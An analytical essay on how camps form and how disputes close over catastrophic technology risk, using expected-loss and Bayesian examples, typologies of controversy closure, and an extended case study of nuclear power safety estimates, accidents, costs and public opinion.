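# How expert and public camps form over catastrophic technology risk, and how such disputes end

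## What the camps are and how a dispute can end

A dispute over catastrophic technology risk is a public controversy about whether a technology could cause mass death or even human extinction, and what to do if it could. Since the 1950s, people have had such disputes over nuclear power, recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), the burning of fossil fuels, genetically modified crops, experiments on dangerous pathogens, and artificial intelligence. Scientists and engineers take both sides, as do governments, companies, campaigners and voters. Some of these disputes faded within a decade, but the one over nuclear power is still going on after seventy years.

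### Three camps on one scale

Positions in these disputes range from "go faster" to "stop". The accelerationist camp thinks delay is worse than the risk, and wants development to speed up or at least go unhindered. The moderate camp wants development to continue under rules, tests or staged limits. The precautionary camp wants to slow, pause or ban the technology until someone shows that it is safe. The borders between camps are rough, since a moderate who demands a very strict test before each new stage is hard to tell apart from a precautionary campaigner who would let development continue if the technology passed. Both might sign a call for a moratorium, a temporary halt to some kind of work.

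These names describe the policy a person wants. That is separate from how likely they think a catastrophe is and which harms they count, so we can't infer the probability they give to catastrophe from the policy they support.

Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss L. Someone who gives the loss a probability p expects to lose pL by doing nothing, so the precaution is worth taking when pL exceeds C, or when p exceeds C/L. Ruth and Omar agree that p is 1%. Ruth counts the loss as 50 times the cost of the precaution, so her threshold is 1/50, or 2%, and she turns the precaution down. Omar counts the loss as 1,000 times the cost, perhaps because he includes the generations who would never be born. His threshold is 0.1%, so he favors the precaution and thinks Ruth is being reckless. They disagree about the size of the loss, not its probability.

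Adding one more option to the same calculation produces all three camps. Suppose a set of rules costs a tenth of C and removes half the risk, while a full halt costs C and removes all of it. A third person, Lena, puts the loss at only five times the cost of a halt, because she is thinking of the patients a delayed medicine would have saved. All three people still put p at 1%.

| | Loss counted | Expected loss | Net gain from rules | Net gain from a halt | Choice |
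|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 5C | 0.05C | −0.075C | −0.95C | neither |
| Ruth | 50C | 0.5C | +0.15C | −0.5C | rules |
| Omar | 1,000C | 10C | +4.9C | +9C | halt |

People can also support the same policy while disagreeing about the risk. Someone who puts p at 5% and the loss at 50C wants the halt, and so does someone who puts p at 0.2% and the loss at 1,000C, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 25. If both sign a petition, a reader can infer little about either person's estimates from their signatures.

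The case for a halt also depends on how well it would work. If a halt removes only a tenth of the risk, because other countries carry on, then Omar's threshold for supporting one rises from 0.1% to 1%, which equals his own estimate of the risk. People could disagree about how much risk a halt would remove. That would be a factual disagreement, a difference over what is so, what will happen or what causes what. How much the unborn should count is a value disagreement, a difference over which outcomes matter, how much, and who may impose risks on whom. Evidence bears on factual disagreements but may not affect disagreements about values.

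The calculation adds up costs and losses as though one person bore both. People who think a company has no right to expose strangers to even a small chance of death will reject it outright, as will people who refuse to let a tiny probability of an enormous loss outweigh everything else. It is probably a poor description of how people in the camps actually reason, but it does show that someone's policy camp need not match their belief about probability at all.

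### Why shared evidence need not close the gap

Even when two sides disagree only about p and everyone reasons correctly, evidence that both accept often will not bring them together.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies a person's old odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. A worried expert might start at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a doubter at 0.1%, or 1 to 999. Worried and unworried forecasters of AI catastrophe have been about this far apart. If both then see evidence that is ten times more likely if the danger is real, the worried expert moves to 10 to 4, about 71%, and the doubter to 10 to 999, about 1%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though they accept the same evidence and agree on its strength.

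| How many times likelier if the danger is real | Worried expert | Doubter | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 2.4% | 0.01% | 2.4 |
| no evidence yet | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 71% | 1% | 70 |
| 63 | 94% | 6% | 88 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 50% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 99.996% | 99% | 1 |

Measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, the gap is the same in every row. Each piece of evidence adds the same amount to both people's log-odds, so the worried expert's odds stay about 250 times the doubter's. In percentage points, the gap widens until the evidence is about 63 times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't, and then shrinks. Evidence that strong may be hard to get unless the catastrophe happens.

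The top row matters for measuring convergence, a narrowing of the gap between the camps' beliefs. Reassuring evidence, such as decades without a disaster, pulls both figures towards zero, so the gap in percentage points almost vanishes. A survey would record this as convergence, even though the gap in log-odds is no smaller.

People can come to agree on a policy when their beliefs, in percentage points, are close to their furthest apart. Suppose both people share Ruth's 2% threshold for acting. Evidence about twenty times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't would bring the doubter over that threshold and the worried expert to roughly 84%. They would then want the same thing done, despite being 82 points apart.

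This assumes that both people agree on how strongly the evidence counts, and in real disputes they often don't. When safety systems contain an accident, one observer takes the accident as a warning and another takes the containment as a successful test. If one multiplies the odds by ten while the other halves them, the gap can grow in log-odds too. Researchers have offered psychological and cultural explanations for these different readings, but philosophers of science have another reason to expect them, even among careful specialists.

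A scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, and the answer depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) credits the original argument to Richard Rudner and its elaboration to Heather Douglas. Douglas allows values an indirect role, in setting the standard of proof, but not a direct one, as reasons to accept or reject a claim. Steel and Whyte object that the same decision can come from values in either role, and they point to the guidelines that drug companies write for their own tests. Torsten Wilholt argues that because every study trades false alarms against missed dangers, relying on another researcher's result means trusting that the researcher weighed those two mistakes roughly as you would have. A precautionary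 reader can therefore doubt an industry's safety study without accusing anyone of fraud.

One clear example is a dispute over sewage, which Beder (1991) describes in *Controversy and Closure*. A 1959 British study, based on five years' work on 43 beaches, found only a "negligible risk to health" from bathing in polluted sea water. Its director, B. Moore, blamed the water for a case of typhoid-type fever only if nothing else could explain it, and found the case more convincing if the water was heavily polluted. He left out stomach upsets and infections of the nose and throat. American researchers instead compared illness among swimmers with illness in a control group, and found significant risks, especially of stomach illness, even in mildly contaminated water. In Beder's reading, Moore presumed the water was safe until proven otherwise. British and Australian authorities kept citing him for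 decades.

### The ways a dispute can end

Most of the terms for how controversies end come from one American research project, which brought together more than thirty scholars between 1978 and 1982. It led to the book *Scientific Controversies* (1987), edited by the philosopher Tristram Engelhardt and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan. Engelhardt used "closure" for the end of a controversy, whatever brought it about.

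*¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú 2005) describes a finer scheme by Ernan McMullin, a philosopher of science who contributed to the book. A controversy ends in resolution when evidence and reasoning, which McMullin calls epistemic factors, decide it. It ends in closure when something else decides it, such as a new law, and in abandonment when the people involved forget it or die, as happened with the quarrel between the anatomists Cajal and Golgi. McMullin's "closure" is narrower than Engelhardt's. The broader sense is more convenient, with closure meaning any ending and resolution meaning one in which evidence and argument persuade the disputants.

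The ethicist Tom Beauchamp had a complaint about the word itself. In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) he points out that it fails to separate a final resolution from an ending that stops short of one, or short of the truth. He distinguishes five senses, which Vallverdú lists as follows:

- sound argument closure, in which a decisive argument wins;
- consensus closure, in which the parties come to agree that one position has prevailed, for whatever reason;
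- procedural closure, in which the matter counts as finished once a procedure laid down beforehand has run its course;
- natural death closure, in which people drift away to other problems;
- negotiation closure, in which the parties strike a bargain that serves enough of their interests.

Consensus is the item on this list most easily mistaken for sound argument, because the two look the same from outside. Beauchamp, quoted by Beder, explains that "the weight of evidence might play no role at all" in producing consensus. It is therefore not enough to find that most experts now agree; one also has to find out why they came to agree.

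Vallverdú adds a "mimetic" variety, in which authorities can agree because they copy one another. In 1969 the United States banned the artificial sweetener cyclamate after studies on rats. Within 72 hours the Swedish and Finnish authorities were preparing to do the same, without having run any tests of their own. The agreement among the three countries therefore reflected only one independent verdict.

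Engelhardt and Caplan merged Beauchamp's and McMullin's schemes into their own list of five ways a dispute can end. They kept loss of interest, consensus, negotiation and sound argument, and included force, in which an outside authority declares a decision, the state uses its power, or funding stops. The historian Everett Mendelsohn noted that the weaker side may be driven off without changing its opinions. Vallverdú recounts that Harvey Wiley, a government scientist, warned President Theodore Roosevelt at a meeting in 1907 that saccharin was harmful. Roosevelt, whose doctor gave it to him every day, replied, "Anybody who says saccharin is injurious to health is an idiot," and saccharin went on sale over Wiley's objections. European governments that had banned saccharin allowed it again during both world wars, when sugar ran short, and restricted it between the wars. Scientists disputed its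 safety until 2000.

Saccharin also fits the sociologist Allan Mazur's view that a public controversy closes when policy is settled, whether or not the science is. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker add that a dispute can end because someone redefines the problem, as the authorities in Sydney tried to do with their sewage. The city's Water Board planned to pipe it further out to sea, where swimmers would not see it. This would solve the problem if the problem was how the beaches looked, and in 1979 the state's pollution regulator had concluded that beaches which met aesthetic standards would be safe enough for health. Beder describes agreement forming first among the Board's engineers and then among the politicians and officials. By the summer of 1988 the public seemed to have accepted the plan as well, but on Good Friday 1989 almost a quarter of a million people came to Bondi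 Beach to protest.

Beder draws two warnings about the typologies from this case. A government can impose a decision by force and present it as the outcome of sound argument, because elected governments usually have to justify themselves by appeal to objective knowledge. And people who seem to have lost interest may have given up because they feel powerless. She also judges that technological controversies are "seldom if ever" closed by sound argument. That is a broad claim to base on a dispute over one city's drains, and the cases of catastrophic risk are a fair test of it. There is reason to expect mixed results. *How history and politics affect closure in biomedical discussions*, another chapter of the 1987 book, applies Beauchamp's scheme to disputes in the Soviet Union and argues that, because of local history and politics, no single method of closure works equally well everywhere.

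### Four accounts of why controversies close

A typology sorts endings but doesn't explain why a dispute ended as it did. In *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making*, Martin and Richards (1995) compare four approaches social scientists have used to try to explain this. The paper presents them as ways to study controversies, but each also implies a prediction of where and when closure should come.

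On the positivist account, better knowledge ends the scientific dispute. Analysts who hold this view take the mainstream scientific position as given and treat any remaining public dispute as a separate, social controversy, which may last indefinitely. If this account is right, expert opinion should shift soon after important new evidence appears, whichever party is in government, and only a few mavericks should hold out, though the public may follow late or never.

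The group politics account explains disputes by the resources each coalition has, and it treats scientific authority as a resource like money, votes, allies and status. A dispute ends when one coalition has enough of these resources to win. If this is right, disputes should end around elections, bankruptcies and changes in funding. The losers should still believe what they believed before, and the dispute should reopen if they regain resources.

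A third group, sociologists of scientific knowledge, studies disputes within science. They explain the beliefs of winners and losers by the same kinds of cause, a principle they call symmetry. They hold that a controversy closes when one side persuades the community that judges the dispute. If they are right, experts should also converge, but the turning point should be a change in which tests the community accepts as proper, and the losing side should still be able to point to real gaps in the winning side's evidence.

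The social structural account explains disputes by lasting patterns of power, such as class, the state, patriarchy or a profession. If it is right, disputes should consistently end in favour of the dominant interest, largely regardless of the evidence, and some dangers should never become controversial at all. Martin and Richards suggest that the motor industry's dominance might explain why people have argued so little about car safety.

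These accounts are harder to tell apart than they sound. Martin and Richards try all four on the claim by the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron that vitamin C, at ten grams or more a day, can control cancer. Specialists at the Mayo Clinic ran two randomised trials, in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. A positivist takes this as a refutation. A sociologist of knowledge replies that the Mayo researchers built the trials around their own idea of how a cancer drug should work, and that the medical profession then denied Pauling a platform and blocked further trials. Martin and Richards lean towards the second reading. It explains well how Pauling lost his audience, but it gives no reason to think that vitamin C works, and it doesn't change the negative results of the two trials. They acknowledge that every approach favours one side, since positivists end up defending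 orthodoxy, while an even-handed treatment gives critics of orthodoxy more credit than they would otherwise get. They advise combining the approaches.

### What to ask of each case

Vallverdú argues that a large controversy consists of several disputes, among researchers, official risk assessors, politicians and the public, and that no single closure ends them all. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a specific part of the controversy over nuclear power or genetically modified crops has ended than whether the whole controversy has.

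Four questions help describe how a dispute ended. The first is whether the experts converged, which requires estimates from before and after, and a check on whether the gap narrowed in log-odds or only in percentage points. The second is whether the public converged, and whether it moved towards the experts or away from them. The third is whether policy settled and has stayed settled through a change of government or a new accident. The fourth is whether the cause was an argument, an event, a procedure, a bargain, force, or boredom. This last question is the hardest because several of these tend to arrive in the same few years. The order in which they came is often the best evidence. It supports the positivist account if expert opinion moved before the money and the votes did, and counts against it if the experts came round only after a government had decided.

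## Nuclear power, 1954 to 2026

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam turns a turbine. The fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat after the reactor has shut down. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and the fragments may escape. People have argued since the 1950s about how often such accidents will happen, how many people they would kill, and whether the electricity is worth the risk.

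### The first worst case

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (Walker and Wellock, 2024) dates the start of civilian nuclear power in the United States to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. One agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had to both promote and regulate the new industry. In September 1954 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter".

Companies held back from nuclear power because insurers would not cover a large accident. Congress was drafting a law to address this and asked how bad an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) answered in 1957 with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740. WASH-740 assumed an accident in which a reactor about a sixth the size of a large modern one lost its cooling water, its emergency cooling and its containment building.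 It estimated that the accident would kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in damage. The AEC polled experts on the likelihood and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would "ever know the exact magnitude" of the figure.

In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, about 8% of the damage estimated in the WASH-740 study. The government would pay $500 million of that. Supporters saw the cap as a concession needed to start the industry, but opponents asked why anyone needed it if accidents were so unlikely. Time magazine later wrote that WASH-740 had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument.

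Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update to WASH-740 in 1964, expecting less severe results. Reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences were worse. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) describes two attempts to estimate the probability of such an accident. One contractor, using the little operating data available, could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years, which allowed for two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second method, based partly on judgment, gave figures between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion. The AEC decided not to publish the results, and released the update in 1973 only after an antinuclear lawyer threatened to sue.

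### Dissent among the experts

The first prominent scientific critics worked at a laboratory that the AEC funded. In late 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, attacked the federal limit on the public's average exposure to radiation, 0.17 rads a year. The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage* reports their calculation that cancer would kill up to 32,000 more people a year if every American received that dose. They assumed that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose, which is now called the linear no-threshold model. Their figure works out to about one death for every 1,000 rads of combined exposure in a population of 200 million. The risk factor that radiation-protection bodies use today is about half that, which would give some 17,000 deaths a year.

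In its *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (1970), the AEC rejected the claim that its standards were inadequate. Its officials pointed out, correctly, that plants exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of the limit, but Gofman and Tamplin were objecting to how much exposure the rules allowed. Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy and Its Impact* traces the creation of BEIR I, a National Academy of Sciences committee on radiation risk, to this dispute. In 1972 the committee kept the linear assumption, estimated that exposure at the limit would cause 3,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, and called the limit unnecessarily high. By then the AEC had proposed much stricter limits on what plants could release. Gofman and Tamplin had therefore won much of the policy they wanted without persuading the agency of their death estimate.

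A second dispute was about emergency cooling. Until 1966 engineers had counted on the containment building to hold in whatever a damaged reactor released. They then realised that a melted core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the industry could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was extremely improbable.

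Experts disagreed widely about how likely a reactor's shutdown system was to fail. General Electric estimated the chance that a reactor would not shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put the failure rate of shutdown systems at about one in 1,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the AEC, called General Electric's figure "nonsense".

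Reactor safety now depended on the pumps that would flood an overheating core. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history, work on a test reactor in Idaho raised doubts about whether these systems would cope. In tests on a small model there in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water escaped through a broken pipe without reaching the core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973. Opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position, and scientists from its own laboratories testified to their doubts. The AEC tightened its rules in December 1973, but the hearings had damaged its reputation as a regulator. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC.

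### How the Rasmussen report multiplied failures

The AEC had already hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a disaster was. Its general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, said, "If it shows just one human life, I'm against it." The study took about 60 people three years, cost $4 million, and became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor, meaning it estimated the frequency of an accident by multiplying the failure rates along each chain of events that leads to it.

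Rasmussen's team used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and traces it back to the parts and people that could have caused it.

The report illustrates the fault tree with electric power. The safety systems need alternating current to run their pumps and direct current for the controls that switch them on. Alternating current is lost only if the outside grid and the station's diesel generators both fail, so the report multiplies those probabilities. If the grid fails 2% of the time and the diesels 5% of the time, the probability of losing alternating current is 0.001. Losing either type of current is enough to stop the safety systems, so the report adds the probability of losing direct current, also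 0.001, for a total of 0.002.

The 0.002 can then go into an event tree. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails eight times in 1,000 even when it has power.

| After the pipe breaks | Chance per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling both work | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.992, about 1 in 10,000 | no melt |
| Power works, cooling fails | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.008, about 8 in 10 million | core melts |
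| Power fails, so cooling cannot run | 0.0001 × 0.002, or 2 in 10 million | core melts |

The two melt sequences add up to one in a million. Rasmussen's team repeated this for thousands of sequences.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. If one grid failure in five comes from a flood that also disables the diesel generators, the chance of losing both rises from 0.001 to 0.0048. Engineers call such linked failures common-cause failures. The team searched hard for them but could not prove it had found them all.

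The team estimated the total chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one melt every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. This was about 50 times the one-in-a-million figure that insiders were used to. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common causes, and large pipe breaks mattered less. But the team expected most melts to cause no early deaths, because the containment would hold for a time and trap most of the radioactivity. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 people would happen once in a million years among 100 reactors, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many.

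The meteorite comparison came from the executive summary, the only part most people read. Its fatality charts counted only deaths soon after the accident, at most 3,300. Cancers appeared separately, as yearly rates beside the normal rate. CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, totaled the fatal cancers in the report's worst case at 45,000 over 50 years. Wellock traces the comparisons with everyday dangers to Ramey, who wanted them for public relations.

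Opinions of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) mostly followed existing loyalties. Muntzing's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* reported that the AEC's regulatory staff thought some of the consequence estimates were too optimistic but were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) disputed the government's use of the study as proof of safety. In 1975 a group of physicists finished a separate study of reactor safety, which did not review WASH-1400. *Physics Today* published their summary, which called for a "greatly expanded" programme of safety research.

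### The Lewis review

Harold Lewis, the chairman of that group of physicists, next led a review of WASH-1400. Congressman Morris Udall, who had misgivings about the study's executive summary, had pressed for the review. The seven reviewers held a wide range of views and included a member of the electricity industry's research institute and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had criticised the study.

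Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the tree method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error was too narrow, because the data were thin, the treatment of common causes was inadequate, and some statistical methods were wrong. They also found the study they reviewed too hard to follow for outsiders to check, and said the study team had evaded some good criticisms. They called its executive summary "a poor description of the contents". In a footnote, von Hippel doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had shown.

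Industry analysts replied in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The two sides still disagreed about the number but agreed that it was less certain than the summary had implied. I would count this as a modest resolution, because it came from argument and went against the interests of some who accepted it.

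On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979), the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. It also told its staff to keep using the method wherever the data were good enough.

### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water. About half the core melted, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) records that the crisis ended without a major release of dangerous radiation. WASH-1400 had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as important. Lewis and colleagues had complained months before that the NRC's priorities did not reflect that finding.

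Engineers and the public learned different things from it. Regulators put more effort into operator training, small equipment failures and emergency planning, and WASH-1400 regained much of its standing. Much of the public turned against building more plants, as a question CBS News asked over three decades shows.

| Poll | Approve of building more nuclear plants |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46% |
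| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | 57% |
| March 2011, after Fukushima | 43% |

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. It had an unstable design and no Western-style containment building, and it burned for days. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and fallout reached much of Europe. Western engineers said, largely correctly, that their reactors could not fail in that way, but this did little to reassure people whose milk and vegetables were contaminated.

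On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded its backup diesel generators. Three cores melted, and well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The accident was a common-cause failure, the kind that makes it misleading to multiply the probabilities of individual failures as if they were independent.

Accidents do not explain every fall in support. In Gallup's long-running polling, support for nuclear energy was lowest in 2016, at 44%, five years after Fukushima, when oil and gas were cheap.

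### Three countries and the question of cost

France committed to nuclear power in 1974, after the oil shock, without a vote in parliament. Some 400 scientists signed an appeal against the programme the next year, and large protests followed, but the state owned the utility and kept building. Reactors came to supply about three-quarters of the country's electricity. A 2015 law set a target of reducing this to half, but President Macron announced new reactors in 2022 and parliament dropped the target in 2023.

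Germany changed course more often. A government of Social Democrats and Greens legislated a phase-out in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives in 2010. After Fukushima, Merkel, a trained physicist, said that the accident had changed her view of the risk. In June 2011 the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close every plant by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. Public support for the policy had faded by then, and a poll that month for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong.

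In the United States, reactor construction stopped mainly for economic reasons. Growth in electricity demand slowed, interest rates rose, and reactors ran far over budget. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. Most of this slump came before the Three Mile Island accident, at a time when 69% of the public approved of building more plants, which is good evidence that neither the accident nor public opposition was the main cause.

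Safety did contribute to those costs. After 1979 the owners of half-built plants had to redesign them while paying interest on the loans. At Shoreham, on Long Island, a dispute over evacuation plans kept a finished reactor that had cost more than $5 billion from ever entering commercial service. But Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour. They attributed only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings to safety rules.

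Recent projects have struggled even with political support. Two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. France's Flamanville 3 was 12 years late. Cost therefore seems to have been the main obstacle to new American plants, while in Germany and Italy voters and politicians closed working plants.

Hess (2026), in *The nuclear lobby getting cold feet about public acceptance?*, divides the nuclear industry's members into those who think economics is their greatest challenge and those who think public acceptance is. *UK Nuclear Professionals Confident, But Warn Of Uncertainties And Challenges* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that almost 80% of the British professionals surveyed were optimistic, but that delays and rising costs were a recurring worry.

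### The 1975 estimate against the record

The world's power reactors have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. A rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years would have produced about one melt in that time. Five large power reactors have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, which is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were one per 20,000 and each melt were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%.

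But the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima had a single cause. Counting three accidents instead of five melted reactors raises the chance of seeing at least that many at the 1975 rate to 8%, which is weak evidence against the estimate. Rasmussen's team also studied only two American plants, of a different type from Chernobyl's, and warned against extending the results beyond 100 reactors and about five years. American plants alone have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the 1975 rate, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 22%.

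The test has other problems. Some smaller or experimental reactors suffered partial melts, and including them would make the record worse. Regulators also changed the plants after each accident, partly because of what they had learned from WASH-1400, so the rate being measured has not stayed the same.

The record is much stronger evidence against the old figure of one in a million. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are nearly 50,000 times likelier at a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year than at one in a million. WASH-740's experts had been judging the likelihood of a worse accident than a meltdown alone, but anyone who believed that meltdowns themselves were that rare should have stopped believing it.

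### Deaths from radiation and deaths from coal

Even if people agreed on how often reactor cores melt, they could still disagree about how many people a meltdown kills. Most of the predicted deaths from Chernobyl are cancers among people who received small doses. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments expected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 people most exposed. Cardis and colleagues (2006) estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, and Greenpeace's 2006 estimate was about 93,000.

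The totals differ partly because they cover different populations. They also depend on how far one trusts the linear model at very low doses. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation declined to give a total for people with low exposures because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable. The disagreement is factual, but health records are unlikely to settle it, because sixteen thousand extra deaths would be too few to detect among the many millions of Europeans who will die of cancer over the same decades.

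Supporters of nuclear power respond by pointing to the deaths caused by fossil fuels. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) multiplied the deaths that coal and gas cause per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, by the electricity that reactors generated from 1971 to 2009. They concluded that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900. They projected that it could prevent another 420,000 to 7 million deaths by the middle of the century.

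Sovacool and colleagues replied the same year that fossil fuel was the wrong comparison, since the money spent on nuclear power could have gone into renewables and efficiency. This objection is much stronger for the future than for the past, because wind and solar power were expensive and scarce in the 1970s and 1980s. Closing a working plant tests that comparison more directly. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019) estimated that Germany's phase-out had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal replaced much of the lost power.

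The dispute over low radiation doses matters when nuclear power is compared with wind and solar, but not when it is compared with coal. Reactors have generated about 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s, so even Greenpeace's estimate of 93,000 deaths from Chernobyl would come to about one death per terawatt-hour, against roughly 25 for coal. Wind and solar cause a few hundredths of a death per terawatt-hour. Nuclear power's rate is about the same on the low estimates of Chernobyl's toll, but many times higher on Greenpeace's.

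### The return of support

Public support for nuclear power has recovered in the United States. The share of Americans who favour building more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to about six in ten in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* put general support at 61% in 2025, one point below the 2010 record.

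Other surveys give higher figures, partly because they word their questions differently. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) noted that four polls agreed on the trend but sometimes differed widely in detail. Bisconti Research (2026) found that 87% believe nuclear energy will be important in meeting the country's electricity needs, a belief that has stayed steady while support has fluctuated. In ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), 81% called nuclear energy important for affordable electricity, but the question combined it with wind and solar. Gallup asked about each source separately in *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), and 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, a record for this question but still below solar at 66% and wind at 55%.

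Fewer Americans support nuclear power when the plant would be in their area. In the trend table from Gallup (2026), 45% would favour a local plant and 53% would oppose one, compared with 34% and 63% in 2001. Opposition is much higher among women (67%) than men (38%). Gallup also finds that seven in ten Americans oppose a local AI data centre, more than now oppose a local reactor.

Opinion has become more favourable elsewhere too, though the evidence is thinner. World Nuclear News' *Cross-party interest in Australian nuclear future, poll suggests* (2026) reports a poll, commissioned by a pro-nuclear group, in which almost two-thirds of Australians said they would consider nuclear power. In Britain, 21% would prioritise nuclear power and 19% solar, according to Sustainability Online's *UK consumers favour nuclear over solar and wind, survey suggests* (2026).

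Many governments have also become more supportive of nuclear power. South Korea abandoned its phase-out in 2022, and more than 20 countries pledged in 2023 to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In 2025 Japan dropped its aim of depending on reactors as little as possible, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor in May 2025.

Climate policy and the energy crisis that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine gave people who had opposed nuclear power reasons to reconsider. Demand from data centres cannot explain most of the change in opinion, because Pew measured 57% support in 2023, a year before the large technology companies began signing nuclear contracts. That demand has had more effect on investment. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed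 in 2019 because it was losing money.

The politics of data centres now shapes the argument for expanding nuclear power. The Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* reports a poll for a conservative group in which 69% of voters backed President Trump's plan to expand it, partly to supply data centres. In ecoAmerica's survey, 70% wanted to require data centres to use clean energy, with nuclear power counted as clean.

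In *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Ties Behind the Campaign* (2026), the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which opposes nuclear power, attributes the revival to a well-funded campaign by donors, investors and industry since 2014, and accuses the Trump administration of slashing safety rules. Such a campaign would fit the group politics account of controversies, but its existence would not show how many minds it changed, especially when fuel prices and climate policy also favored nuclear power.

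One of those rules concerns radiation risk, the subject Gofman and Tamplin had argued over. In May 2025 Trump, who wanted more reactors, ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model. The model had remained in use through half a century of scientific argument.

### What converged

Specialists on both sides came to accept probabilistic risk assessment as a way to find weak points in a plant, and no serious analyst now treats a core melt as a one-in-a-million event. Some of this agreement came from argument before 1979, and the rest came from the accidents. Specialists still disagree about how many deaths low doses of radiation cause, and about whether new reactors are a better use of money than renewables.

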